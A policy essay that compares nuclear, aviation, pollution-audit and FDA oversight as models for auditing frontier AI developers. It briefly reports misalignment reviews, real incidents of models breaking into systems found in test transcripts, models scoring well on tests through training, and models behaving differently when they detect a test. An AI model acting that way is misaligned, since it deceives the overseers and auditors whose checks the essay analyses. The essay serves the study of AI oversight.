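Inspectors who work inside a company every day may come to see things as its managers do, even if they aren't corrupt. An evaluator who has watched Larkfield's engineers work until midnight on a filter may find it hard to write that the filter is inadequate. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, why it had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. Beim described its culture as too deferential to the banks, and one employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job.

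The NRC tries to prevent this by limiting inspectors' social ties with plant employees and their time at each plant. It discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships. Inspectors may stay at one plant for at most seven years, up from five. In 1997 the agency's staff wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, but they were already planning a trial of seven years to balance objectivity against experience (NRC, 1997). This is thin evidence for rotation because it rests on the agency's own impression, and nobody seems to have compared plants whose inspectors moved with plants whose inspectors stayed.

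Rotating inspectors means losing their knowledge of the site. When the NRC gave resident inspectors more freedom over their hours in 2026, an NRC commissioner argued that they understand their sites' weaknesses better than anyone else at the agency. If an evaluator needs a year to learn a company, about 14% of evaluators are still learning at any time under seven-year terms, compared with half under two-year terms. A team of eight on four-year terms would lose two people a year, leaving six who know the company.

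Shorter terms probably do less harm in AI than in nuclear power. An inspector's knowledge of an old reactor's pumps stays useful for decades, while most of what an evaluator learned about a model in 2024 was of little use by 2026. What she learned about the people, such as which managers tend to play down bad results, stays useful for longer, and she can pass some of it on to her successor. But rotation causes a problem when there are only a few fierce competitors, because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic takes OpenAI's secrets with her, and both companies may tell her less as a result.

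Leicht expects capture to be worst while developers can choose whether to admit evaluators, because one who criticizes a developer may not be let back in. A legal right of access would remove that fear, but not the hope of a job at a developer. The usual remedy for that is a waiting period before officials may join a firm they have overseen. This would clash with rotation, because with only six developers, an evaluator who had moved a few times could be barred from jobs at most of them.

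A cheaper check is to have visiting specialists rerun a few of the embedded team's tests each year without knowing its conclusions. If the team at one developer kept rating risks lower than the visitors did, the regulator would have a reason to replace the team's members before their terms ended.

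## Delegated inspection: aircraft makers and outside AI auditors

A regulator can give official duties to a company's employees instead of sending in its own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on this arrangement. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

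### How the FAA delegates

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its maker must show that the design meets many safety requirements, and someone has to check each calculation and test. US aviation officials have delegated some of their work to private individuals since the 1920s, when they appointed doctors to examine pilots. They later appointed engineers as well. A designated engineering representative often works for the aircraft maker, but the FAA appoints the representative, decides what they may approve (the strength of a wing, for example) and supervises their work directly.

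The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in a 2005 rule. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a whole organisation, which then manages the employees who act for the agency. FAA staff check how well this system works and still handle the approvals they consider most important. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one aircraft maker was approving about 90% of the design decisions on its own aircraft.

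Around 2020, about 1,500 Boeing employees held delegated authority, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, according to investigations by the inspector general and the House Transportation Committee. If each of those employees made one significant decision a week, they would make 75,000 a year. If the 45 staff each spent all of their 1,600 working hours a year reviewing those decisions, they would have just under an hour for each one.

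### What the FAA missed at Boeing

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 report by the inspector general. During the same project, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they were unfamiliar with MCAS.

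The House committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. At least four Boeing employees with delegated authority knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39% of the delegated employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

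Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve each of these employees individually, lets them contact FAA staff directly and penalises managers who interfere with their work. It also restricts the FAA from delegating review of the most critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, including how fast pilots will react.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Everyone survived. Factory workers had removed the panel so that others could repair rivets, and had put it back without its four bolts. They left no record of the removal, so inspectors had no reason to check the bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and faulted the FAA for failing to detect repeated problems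 of this kind.

The door plug failure is weak evidence against delegation itself. FAA inspectors themselves had issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX since 2019, but by the time of certification the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. Mike Whitaker, then the agency's head, said it had relied too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspection. He planned to have 55 inspectors at Boeing and its fuselage supplier.

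Pressure on delegated employees continued after the 2020 law. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated colleague to sign off an aircraft that the colleague thought did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. Later that month, the agency began letting Boeing issue final certificates for some aircraft again, but only in alternate weeks. It had already renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, so delegation continues in 2026, under closer FAA inspection than before the blowout.

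### Why one company was hard to oversee

Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, but overseeing it is still hard for the FAA. One aircraft involves thousands of technical decisions, and most of the people who understand them work for the company. The FAA also can't credibly threaten to close a manufacturer that airlines, the armed forces and much of American industry depend on. And it has no second American airliner maker to compare with Boeing, whereas an official who oversees five AI developers may notice that one of them tests far less than the others.

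Flying has generally remained safe under delegation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of a scheduled US airliner killed more than one person, and employees with delegated authority had helped certify many of the aircraft in service. Pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation deserve much of the credit. Still, the record suggests that a regulator can safely delegate much routine checking when engineers agree on what a safe design looks like. MCAS was new, and the people checking it disagreed with, or didn't know about, the assumptions its safety depended on. Much of what a frontier developer does is also new, and engineers don't yet agree on how to make it safe.

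### The White House accord

The nearest American equivalent for AI is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

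If Larkfield joined the accord, its internal team would be in much the same position as Boeing's delegated employees, but without a regulator like the FAA overseeing it. No official would approve the team's members, and the accord provides no penalty for a manager who told them to stop worrying about the water-utility result. The external auditor therefore matters more than it would in aviation.

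The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The six companies have until December 31 to hire auditors, form their internal teams and publish a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that the minimum standards for those controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so an auditor hired on time could spend a month without even the company's own minimum standards to audit against. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

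In October the administration's AI task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, six weeks after the deadline for hiring auditors, so officials will probably have to decide whether voluntary audits are enough before they have read many of them.

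### Licensed auditors in Congress and the states

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June 2026, would let the government decide who may audit frontier developers. Every large frontier developer would have to retain at least one independent verification organisation licensed by CAISSI, the government's testing centre. These private organisations would continually assess whether the developer was doing enough about cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The draft would still make CAISSI much bigger, authorising $100 million a year for it, compared with its appropriation of $15 million, and letting it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

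Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks Congress should not pass it unchanged, mainly because it would override too many state laws. Under the draft, the centre would have to write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and funding, what an audit must include and when an auditor loses its licence. It could penalise a developer for not hiring an auditor or for withholding records. But Bullock points out that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its files might not have to act on the findings. Larkfield, for example, could launch on schedule even if its auditor found its filters inadequate. Trahan's office has indicated that it may fix this.

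On July 23 the main parts of the draft became a bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As introduced, it sorts developers into tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to publish information and report incidents. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit. Only the largest, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed verification organisation for ongoing assessment. Those organisations would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model.

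This partly closes the gap that Bullock found, because a sufficiently alarming audit could stop a launch. But the bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An auditor who found Larkfield's testing careless could not trigger the emergency power without showing that a disaster of that size was imminent. As introduced, the bill also included no funding for the new office that would run the system.

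Illinois already has a law requiring audits. It says auditors must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." According to Bullock, the law gives no state agency explicit power to define these requirements, and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete on leniency until only the fear of lawsuits discourages a company from hiring the most lenient one.

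Ball is more hopeful about competition. His plan would let developers choose among government-approved private certifiers, each of which could have its own standards and methods. He thinks this could work without a large, immediate increase in government capacity, partly because so few companies build frontier systems. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. These would have to be strong, because developers may care more about passing an audit than about its quality.

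### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers evidence of how lenient such auditors can be. Certain factories there must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran the two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). About half, chosen at random, stayed in the existing system, in which each factory picked and paid its own auditor.

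For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). In repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were picking numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as complying when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to the researchers finding better auditors.

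Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved. Honest audits therefore changed what companies did, at least where a regulator was ready to punish the worst violations. Gujarat later adopted random assignment.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because it introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A Gujarati factory owner may also find it easier to influence an auditor than a famous AI company would, because journalists and rivals are watching the company. On the other hand, a false pollution reading is fairly easy to expose, since anyone with the right equipment can measure the same chimney again.

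A second team can repeat parts of an AI audit, such as the attacks on Larkfield's mock water utility or the count of employees who can copy the model's weights. But the most important judgements are harder to repeat. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Developers don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could prove true or false, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Good scores on a published test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about the same model, which would let a lenient auditor pass off leniency as a difference of opinion.

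### Too few clients

A small number of developers makes this problem worse. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients who each bring in the same profit. One of them deserves a bad report and will leave if it gets one. If the auditor writes a false clean report instead, it keeps the client, but there is a probability *p* that the regulator finds out and withdraws its licence, which costs it all *n* clients. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth when *p* × *n* is greater than 1, or when:

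p > 1/n

If three auditors share six developers, each has two clients, and the regulator must catch more than half of all false reports to deter lying. With sixty developers, each auditor has 20 clients, and the regulator needs to catch only one false report in 20. An auditor with a single client has nothing extra to lose by lying, whatever the regulator does.Oversight by private auditors therefore favors having more developers, whereas the usual argument for having few is that officials can watch each one closely.

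Real auditors also care about their reputation and about the truth, and a law could add fines or prison for fraud. Assigning auditors to developers, as in Gujarat, addresses the cause more directly, because an auditor no longer loses the client by writing a harsh report. With six developers, an auditor could spend three years with each before moving to the next. The developers could pay into a common fund, and the regulator could set the auditors' fees. The regulator wouldn't need many officials for this, but some would have to be able to repeat part of an audit and recognise a bad one.

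### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best record of what an outside review of a frontier developer achieves comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has published several of these reviews, with different amounts of access.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had invited METR to review the report, and METR was still willing to disagree with it in public.

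In October METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk that a model would pursue goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

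Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They found the report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. This is a useful result for a light review, but a regulator who saw only the words "low risk" could easily miss that the judgement might not hold for the next, more capable model.

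METR got much more access for its next review, published on November 5, including a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models as of July 15. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR published this disagreement sixteen weeks after July 15. At Google's autumn pace, a developer would release about seven models in that time.

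METR also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the same day, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The report states the main conclusions freely and lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have judged differently. A government official with a right to see the full version could check that judgement, which is one reason to give regulators the same access as auditors.

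Outside review can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting material for METR in August came across more transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious.

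No auditor could repeat this search by hand. At ten minutes each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 960 working years to read. An auditor could read a random 1,000 of them in about 170 hours. If Claude had missed nothing in those 1,000, the auditor could be 95% confident that it had missed something in fewer than about 0.3% of all the transcripts. But 0.3% is still more than 27,000 transcripts, and even one serious break-in would matter. The auditor would learn more by planting fake incidents, as an embedded evaluator might.

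### How many auditors there are

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an embedded team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time.

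METR's published disagreements are some evidence of its independence, but Anthropic chose to let METR in, and a company that expected worse findings might not. A law could require access and set rules on conflicts of interest. But rules as strict as those for accountants might disqualify many of the people who know most about frontier models, since their friends and former colleagues tend to work for the developers.

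Few organisations could do the work. METR and Apollo Research, the other testing group that Leicht considers a candidate, each had a few dozen staff in 2025, including people who don't evaluate models. Putting eight evaluators at each of the accord's six signatories, as in the earlier staffing estimate, would take 48 people. The large accounting firms have far more staff and long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. They could probably confirm that Larkfield ran its water-utility test and that the right manager signed the result. But to judge whether the test was any good, they would have to hire from the same small group of experts as METR, the government and the developers.

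With private auditors, the government therefore needs fewer staff, but the total number of experts needed falls only slightly. A regulator that repeated a tenth of the work of those 48 evaluators would need about five people of its own, plus a few to license auditors and read their reports, but someone would still have to find and train the 48.

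## Product approval funded by company fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hires its own experts and bills the industry for much of the cost. In fiscal year 2024 it had the equivalent of 7,542 full-time staff for human drugs alone, according to GAO's February 2026 review, *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. The agency decides whether each new drug may go on sale, in an industry with 13,711 registered manufacturing sites. The FDA is the best counterexample to the claim that a government can't closely oversee many firms.

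### The bargain of 1992

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines reached patients in other countries first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The delays cost companies sales, and the agency couldn't afford more reviewers. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for a promise to meet review deadlines.

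Companies had good reason to accept the fees. A drug with $1 billion in annual sales brings in $2.7 million a day, so today's application fee equals less than two days of sales.

The FDA's fee for a drug application is $4,600,753 in fiscal year 2027 if the application needs clinical data, and half as much if it doesn't, according to the agency's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five products per application. A small business can ask the agency to waive the fee on its first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. The FDA sets the fees by dividing up the total it needs. For fiscal year 2026 that total was $1.556 billion, with 20% to come from applications and 80% from an expected 2,815 annual product fees, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

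For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. These periods start after a 60-day initial check, so companies wait about twelve months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives these as today's median approval times. Reviews are much faster than they were in 1992, but the Chamber slightly overstates the improvement under the law by comparing a 1992 average with a current median. A few very slow reviews can raise an average but have little effect on a median.

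Company fees paid for a much larger staff at the FDA. The prescription drug fees that the agency could collect rose from about $459 million in fiscal year 2008 to about $1.4 billion in 2024, and its human drug staff grew from 2,996 to 7,542. In 2023, fees of all kinds supplied 66% of the $2.24 billion human drug budget ($1.48 billion), up from 48% in 2008.

Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published its proposed agreement with industry in August 2026 and must send a final version to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The proposal would halve the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States and lower the programme's base revenue by about $48 million. A senior FDA official doesn't expect the midterm elections to affect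 renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

Fees have not protected the FDA's staff from politics. In March 2025 the administration proposed cutting about 3,500 of the agency's nearly 20,000 posts. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, after the layoffs and early retirements of 2025.

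### Why drug review copes with so many companies

Drug companies produce most of the evidence. A company tests a drug on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, then often on thousands, and pays for all of it. FDA reviewers advise on the design of the trials and check the results, but they don't have to run the trials. They don't have to look for new drugs either, because a company can't sell one without applying.

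The FDA also reviews products one at a time. It can judge a heart drug without understanding everything else its maker does, and reviewers spend little time on a company with no application under review. An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, so the trial results still apply to tablets sold months later.

The FDA sets simpler requirements for products that carry less risk. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug matches one the FDA has already approved, but doesn't have to repeat the large trials. The application fee for a generic in fiscal year 2026 was $358,247, about a thirteenth of the full fee for a new drug. Some over-the-counter medicines need no individual approval if they follow a published standard.

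Even so, drug review requires a large staff. The table shows the combined workload of the FDA's two centres for drugs and biological products in fiscal year 2024.

| Work covered by prescription drug fees | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications for new drugs | 127 |
| Requests to add or change a use | 281 |
| Labelling changes | 1,108 |
| Manufacturing changes | 3,296 |
| Meetings with companies, including written replies | 4,951 |
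| Active files on experimental drugs | 11,888 |

The FDA spent $1.14 billion on pay and benefits for this work. At the agency's average of $192,601 per full-time post, that is about 5,900 people, or 46 for each new drug application. Most of them work on drugs that are still in trials or already on sale, so a single review takes far fewer than 46. But 46 people working 1,600 hours each would put in about 74,000 hours, compared with the 2,000 hours allowed earlier for reviewing one of Larkfield's models. The FDA's example therefore suggests that a government can oversee many firms if it hires thousands of experts, but it gives no reason to think that 150 would be enough.

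The FDA could hire thousands because universities were already training many doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians. An AI regulator would recruit from a much smaller profession.

### Overdue factories and a flood of e-cigarettes

The FDA is much less successful at inspecting factories. In fiscal year 2023 it made 1,065 drug inspections, 36% fewer than in 2019, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). It had 4,743 sites to inspect, 2,763 of them abroad. If it had spread its visits evenly, it would have inspected each site about once every four and a half years. It made 90 inspections in China, which had 487 sites, so the interval there would have been more than five years.

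The pandemic made this worse by stopping most inspections in March 2020. In September 2024 the Associated Press counted about 2,000 drug plants that the FDA had not revisited for a routine inspection since before the pandemic. In December 2022 the FDA began investigating an outbreak of drug-resistant infections in which some patients went blind or died. The infections came from contaminated eye drops made in an Indian factory that the agency had never inspected. Inspectors later found that the factory had not followed its procedures for keeping out microbes.

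Foreign factories can also prepare more easily for inspections. The FDA has usually given them weeks of notice and has often relied on them to supply the interpreter. It has been testing unannounced visits in India and China since 2022, and made more of them in fiscal year 2026 than in the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*. But for safety, it sends two inspectors on these visits instead of the one it usually sent before.

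The main obstacle is staffing. The FDA's general pool of drug inspectors has about 230 posts. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into the pool and lost 105. Inspectors complained about travel, pay, workload and training. At the end of that period, seven of the nine inspector posts in the China office were empty, as were four of the seven in India. A new inspector can take two or three years to train, so replacing an experienced inspector with a recruit reduces the agency's capacity to inspect until the recruit is trained, even when the headcount stays the same. GAO recommended a plan to keep inspectors from leaving, but the FDA has not yet fully carried it out.

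In fiscal year 2025 the FDA accepted 392 routine inspections by foreign regulators in place of its own, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. AI regulators in Washington, London and Brussels could share work similarly, since they would all be examining the same few developers' models.

The FDA's oversight of food is in a worse state than its oversight of drugs. A 2011 law required the agency to reach 19,200 foreign food inspections a year, but it averaged 917 a year from 2018 to 2023 (Flynn 2026, *Today's Topic*). Part of the reason may be that almost none of the food budget comes from fees, so no paying company is waiting for an inspection by a deadline. Congress may also have set a target that no agency could meet.

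The FDA's tobacco program shows that fees alone don't prevent a backlog. Fees from tobacco companies cover the program's entire cost, which came to $693 million in 2023. When the FDA required applications for e-cigarettes already on sale, companies applied for more than six million products by the September 2020 deadline, including about 4.5 million from one company. The agency struggled to hire enough staff, and in October 2022 more than 50,000 tobacco products were still on the market awaiting a decision. E-cigarette makers, who had created most of this work, paid no fees, because the law imposes them only on makers of certain older products such as cigarettes and cigars.

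AI regulators could easily face the same problem. A short fine-tuning run makes a new model, just as changing a flavour or nicotine strength makes a new e-cigarette, so thousands of downstream developers could each file dozens of applications. High application fees would discourage this, and so would a rule that let officials quickly reject incomplete applications, as the FDA did with the 4.5 million.

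### Deadlines and safety

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the drug review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that after 1992, approvals clustered in the last weeks before a deadline. They then checked whether drugs approved in the final two months had more problems once on sale than drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% interval |
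|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be small or very large. The study was also observational, and reviewers may take longest over the drugs that are hardest to assess, which could be riskier however long the review lasts. Difficulty is not an obvious explanation, though, because the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which were presumably at least as hard to assess.

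FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records did not support the finding. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and still found a link. In a 2012 paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter and a different team reported that approvals just before the deadline led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Their evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

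Other researchers disagree about whether faster review in general is more dangerous. In 2008 the economist Mary Olson found more reports of serious side effects for drugs that the FDA had reviewed quickly. In the same year, Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang found no such effect after adjusting for differences between the drugs. Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) found that, with up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before it. Regulators may also have become more willing to issue warnings over those years, so the law may not be the cause.

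Delay harms patients too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to drugs under the law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if all the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn was attributed to the law, they estimated that at most about 56,000 years of life had been lost. On these figures, the deadlines were worth having, even if some led to bad decisions.

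This calculation is harder for AI. A sick patient may die waiting for a drug, while a company waiting six weeks for a better model can usually keep using the old one. A dangerous drug harms the people who take it until someone notices the pattern, but a model that helps an attacker shut down a water system could do most of its damage in a day. Both differences favour looser deadlines for AI, at least for models with dangerous abilities. One way to loosen them is a target like the FDA's 90%, which lets reviewers take longer over the hardest tenth of cases.

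### Whom the fees influence

Consumer advocates have long argued that an agency dependent on industry fees will come to treat companies as its customers. The FDA does negotiate its performance goals with industry every five years, and if Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers.

But the fees give the FDA little reason to approve any particular drug. A company pays when it applies and gets no refund if the FDA rejects the drug. An approved drug does owe annual fees, but the FDA sets its total fee revenue first, so an extra product mostly lowers the fee for everyone else. A company that dislikes the FDA's decision also can't switch to a rival agency, the way a factory owner can switch private auditors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still complains that the FDA rejects too many drugs that it later approves, which would be surprising if the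 fees were buying approvals.

How the agency spends the fees is stronger evidence of influence. At first, the law barred the FDA from using them to monitor drugs after approval. Congress loosened this restriction in 2002 and loosened it much further in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had turned out to cause heart attacks. Fees for medical devices still pay for only a narrow range of monitoring after sale. Companies want quick decisions and have much less reason to pay for later checks for problems. A law on AI fees should therefore explicitly allow, from the start, spending on inspections, incident investigation and tests of models already in use.

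### What an AI regulator would charge

Several writers have proposed a similar agency for AI. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends requiring approval at several points in a model's development and making the developer prove that the model is safe. Daniel Carpenter, of the deadline study, and Carson Ezell are more cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires certain experiments and then decides, at least partly on the results, whether a product may be sold. They think the system used for drugs would suit frontier AI badly if lawmakers simply copied it, though better testing methods could make approval regulation more workable.

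Money would not be the main difficulty. Drug review costs the FDA about $300,000 per full-time post, including overheads. An AI regulator would have to pay its experts more and buy computing power, so the earlier figure of $400,000 per post is more realistic. At that rate, a regulator with 300 experts would cost $120 million a year. The first two rows of the table divide that cost equally among the firms. The last row uses the earlier assumptions about close oversight, under which overseeing each firm takes 24,000 hours a year.

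| Case | Experts | Annual cost | Fee per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 firms | 300 | $120 million | $20 million |
| 200 firms, same staff | 300 | $120 million | $600,000 |
| 200 firms, all overseen closely | About 3,040 | $1.2 billion | $6.1 million |

If Larkfield has annual revenue of $40 billion, a $20 million fee would be 0.05% of that. Even the 3,040 experts in the last row would be fewer than half the number of people the FDA employs to work on human drugs.

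Equal fees would be much harder for small firms to pay. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would pay 6% of that in the second case and 61% in the third. In the second case, it would also get little oversight for its fee. After shared work such as writing standards, 300 experts have 420,000 hours left, which is 70,000 hours for each of six firms but only 2,100 for each of 200.

The regulator could charge in proportion to revenue. Suppose six of the 200 firms earn $40 billion each and the other 194 earn $10 million each. To raise $120 million, the six would pay about $19.8 million each and the others about $5,000 each. This is fairer to small firms, but the six would supply 99% of the budget. If Larkfield left the country or stopped developing frontier models, the regulator would lose enough money to pay about 50 experts. The FDA doesn't depend this heavily on any one company. A company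 with 50 fee-paying drugs would have supplied 1.4% of the agency's prescription drug fees in 2026.

Having few developers makes each one easier to watch but gives it more influence over a regulator funded by fees. Congress could reduce that influence by fixing the total fees in law and making the remaining firms cover any shortfall if one leaves. It could also exclude industry from setting the regulator's goals. The FDA keeps 10 to 14 weeks of spending in reserve, and an AI regulator with only six companies paying fees would need more, perhaps a year's worth. Funding the regulator from ordinary taxes would avoid the problem altogether, but it would then have to compete for money in every budget.

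### Where a model is unlike a drug

The first difficulty Carpenter and Ezell identify is deciding what the product is. For a drug, it is a substance at a particular dose for a particular illness. Larkfield's product could be the trained model, the model plus its filters, or the chat service its customers use. A review of the chat service would reveal little about the risk from stolen weights, while a review of the model alone would leave out the filters that make it safer. Responsibility is also spread among the developer, the companies that modify its model and those that deploy it, so perhaps no single applicant has all the evidence.

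Models also change after release. The FDA handles thousands of manufacturing changes a year, but most are meant to keep the drug the same, whereas developers update models to make them behave differently. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI. It lets their makers submit a plan for future changes with the original application, then make those changes without applying again. This works when a device has one job, such as finding tumours on a scan, because the maker can retest it on the same kind of scan after each change. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of jobs to retest. A plan could still cover modest updates if Larkfield agreed to rerun the water-utility test each time and stop if the model's success rate rose above a set level.

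A deeper problem is that AI models have no equivalent to a clinical trial. In a typical large drug trial, researchers divide patients at random between the drug and a comparison treatment, having decided beforehand what result would count as success. This shows fairly clearly how the drug affects patients like those in the trial. The worst harms from a model depend on what a determined attacker does with it, and testers can't draw a random sample of future attackers. Unlike drugs, some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

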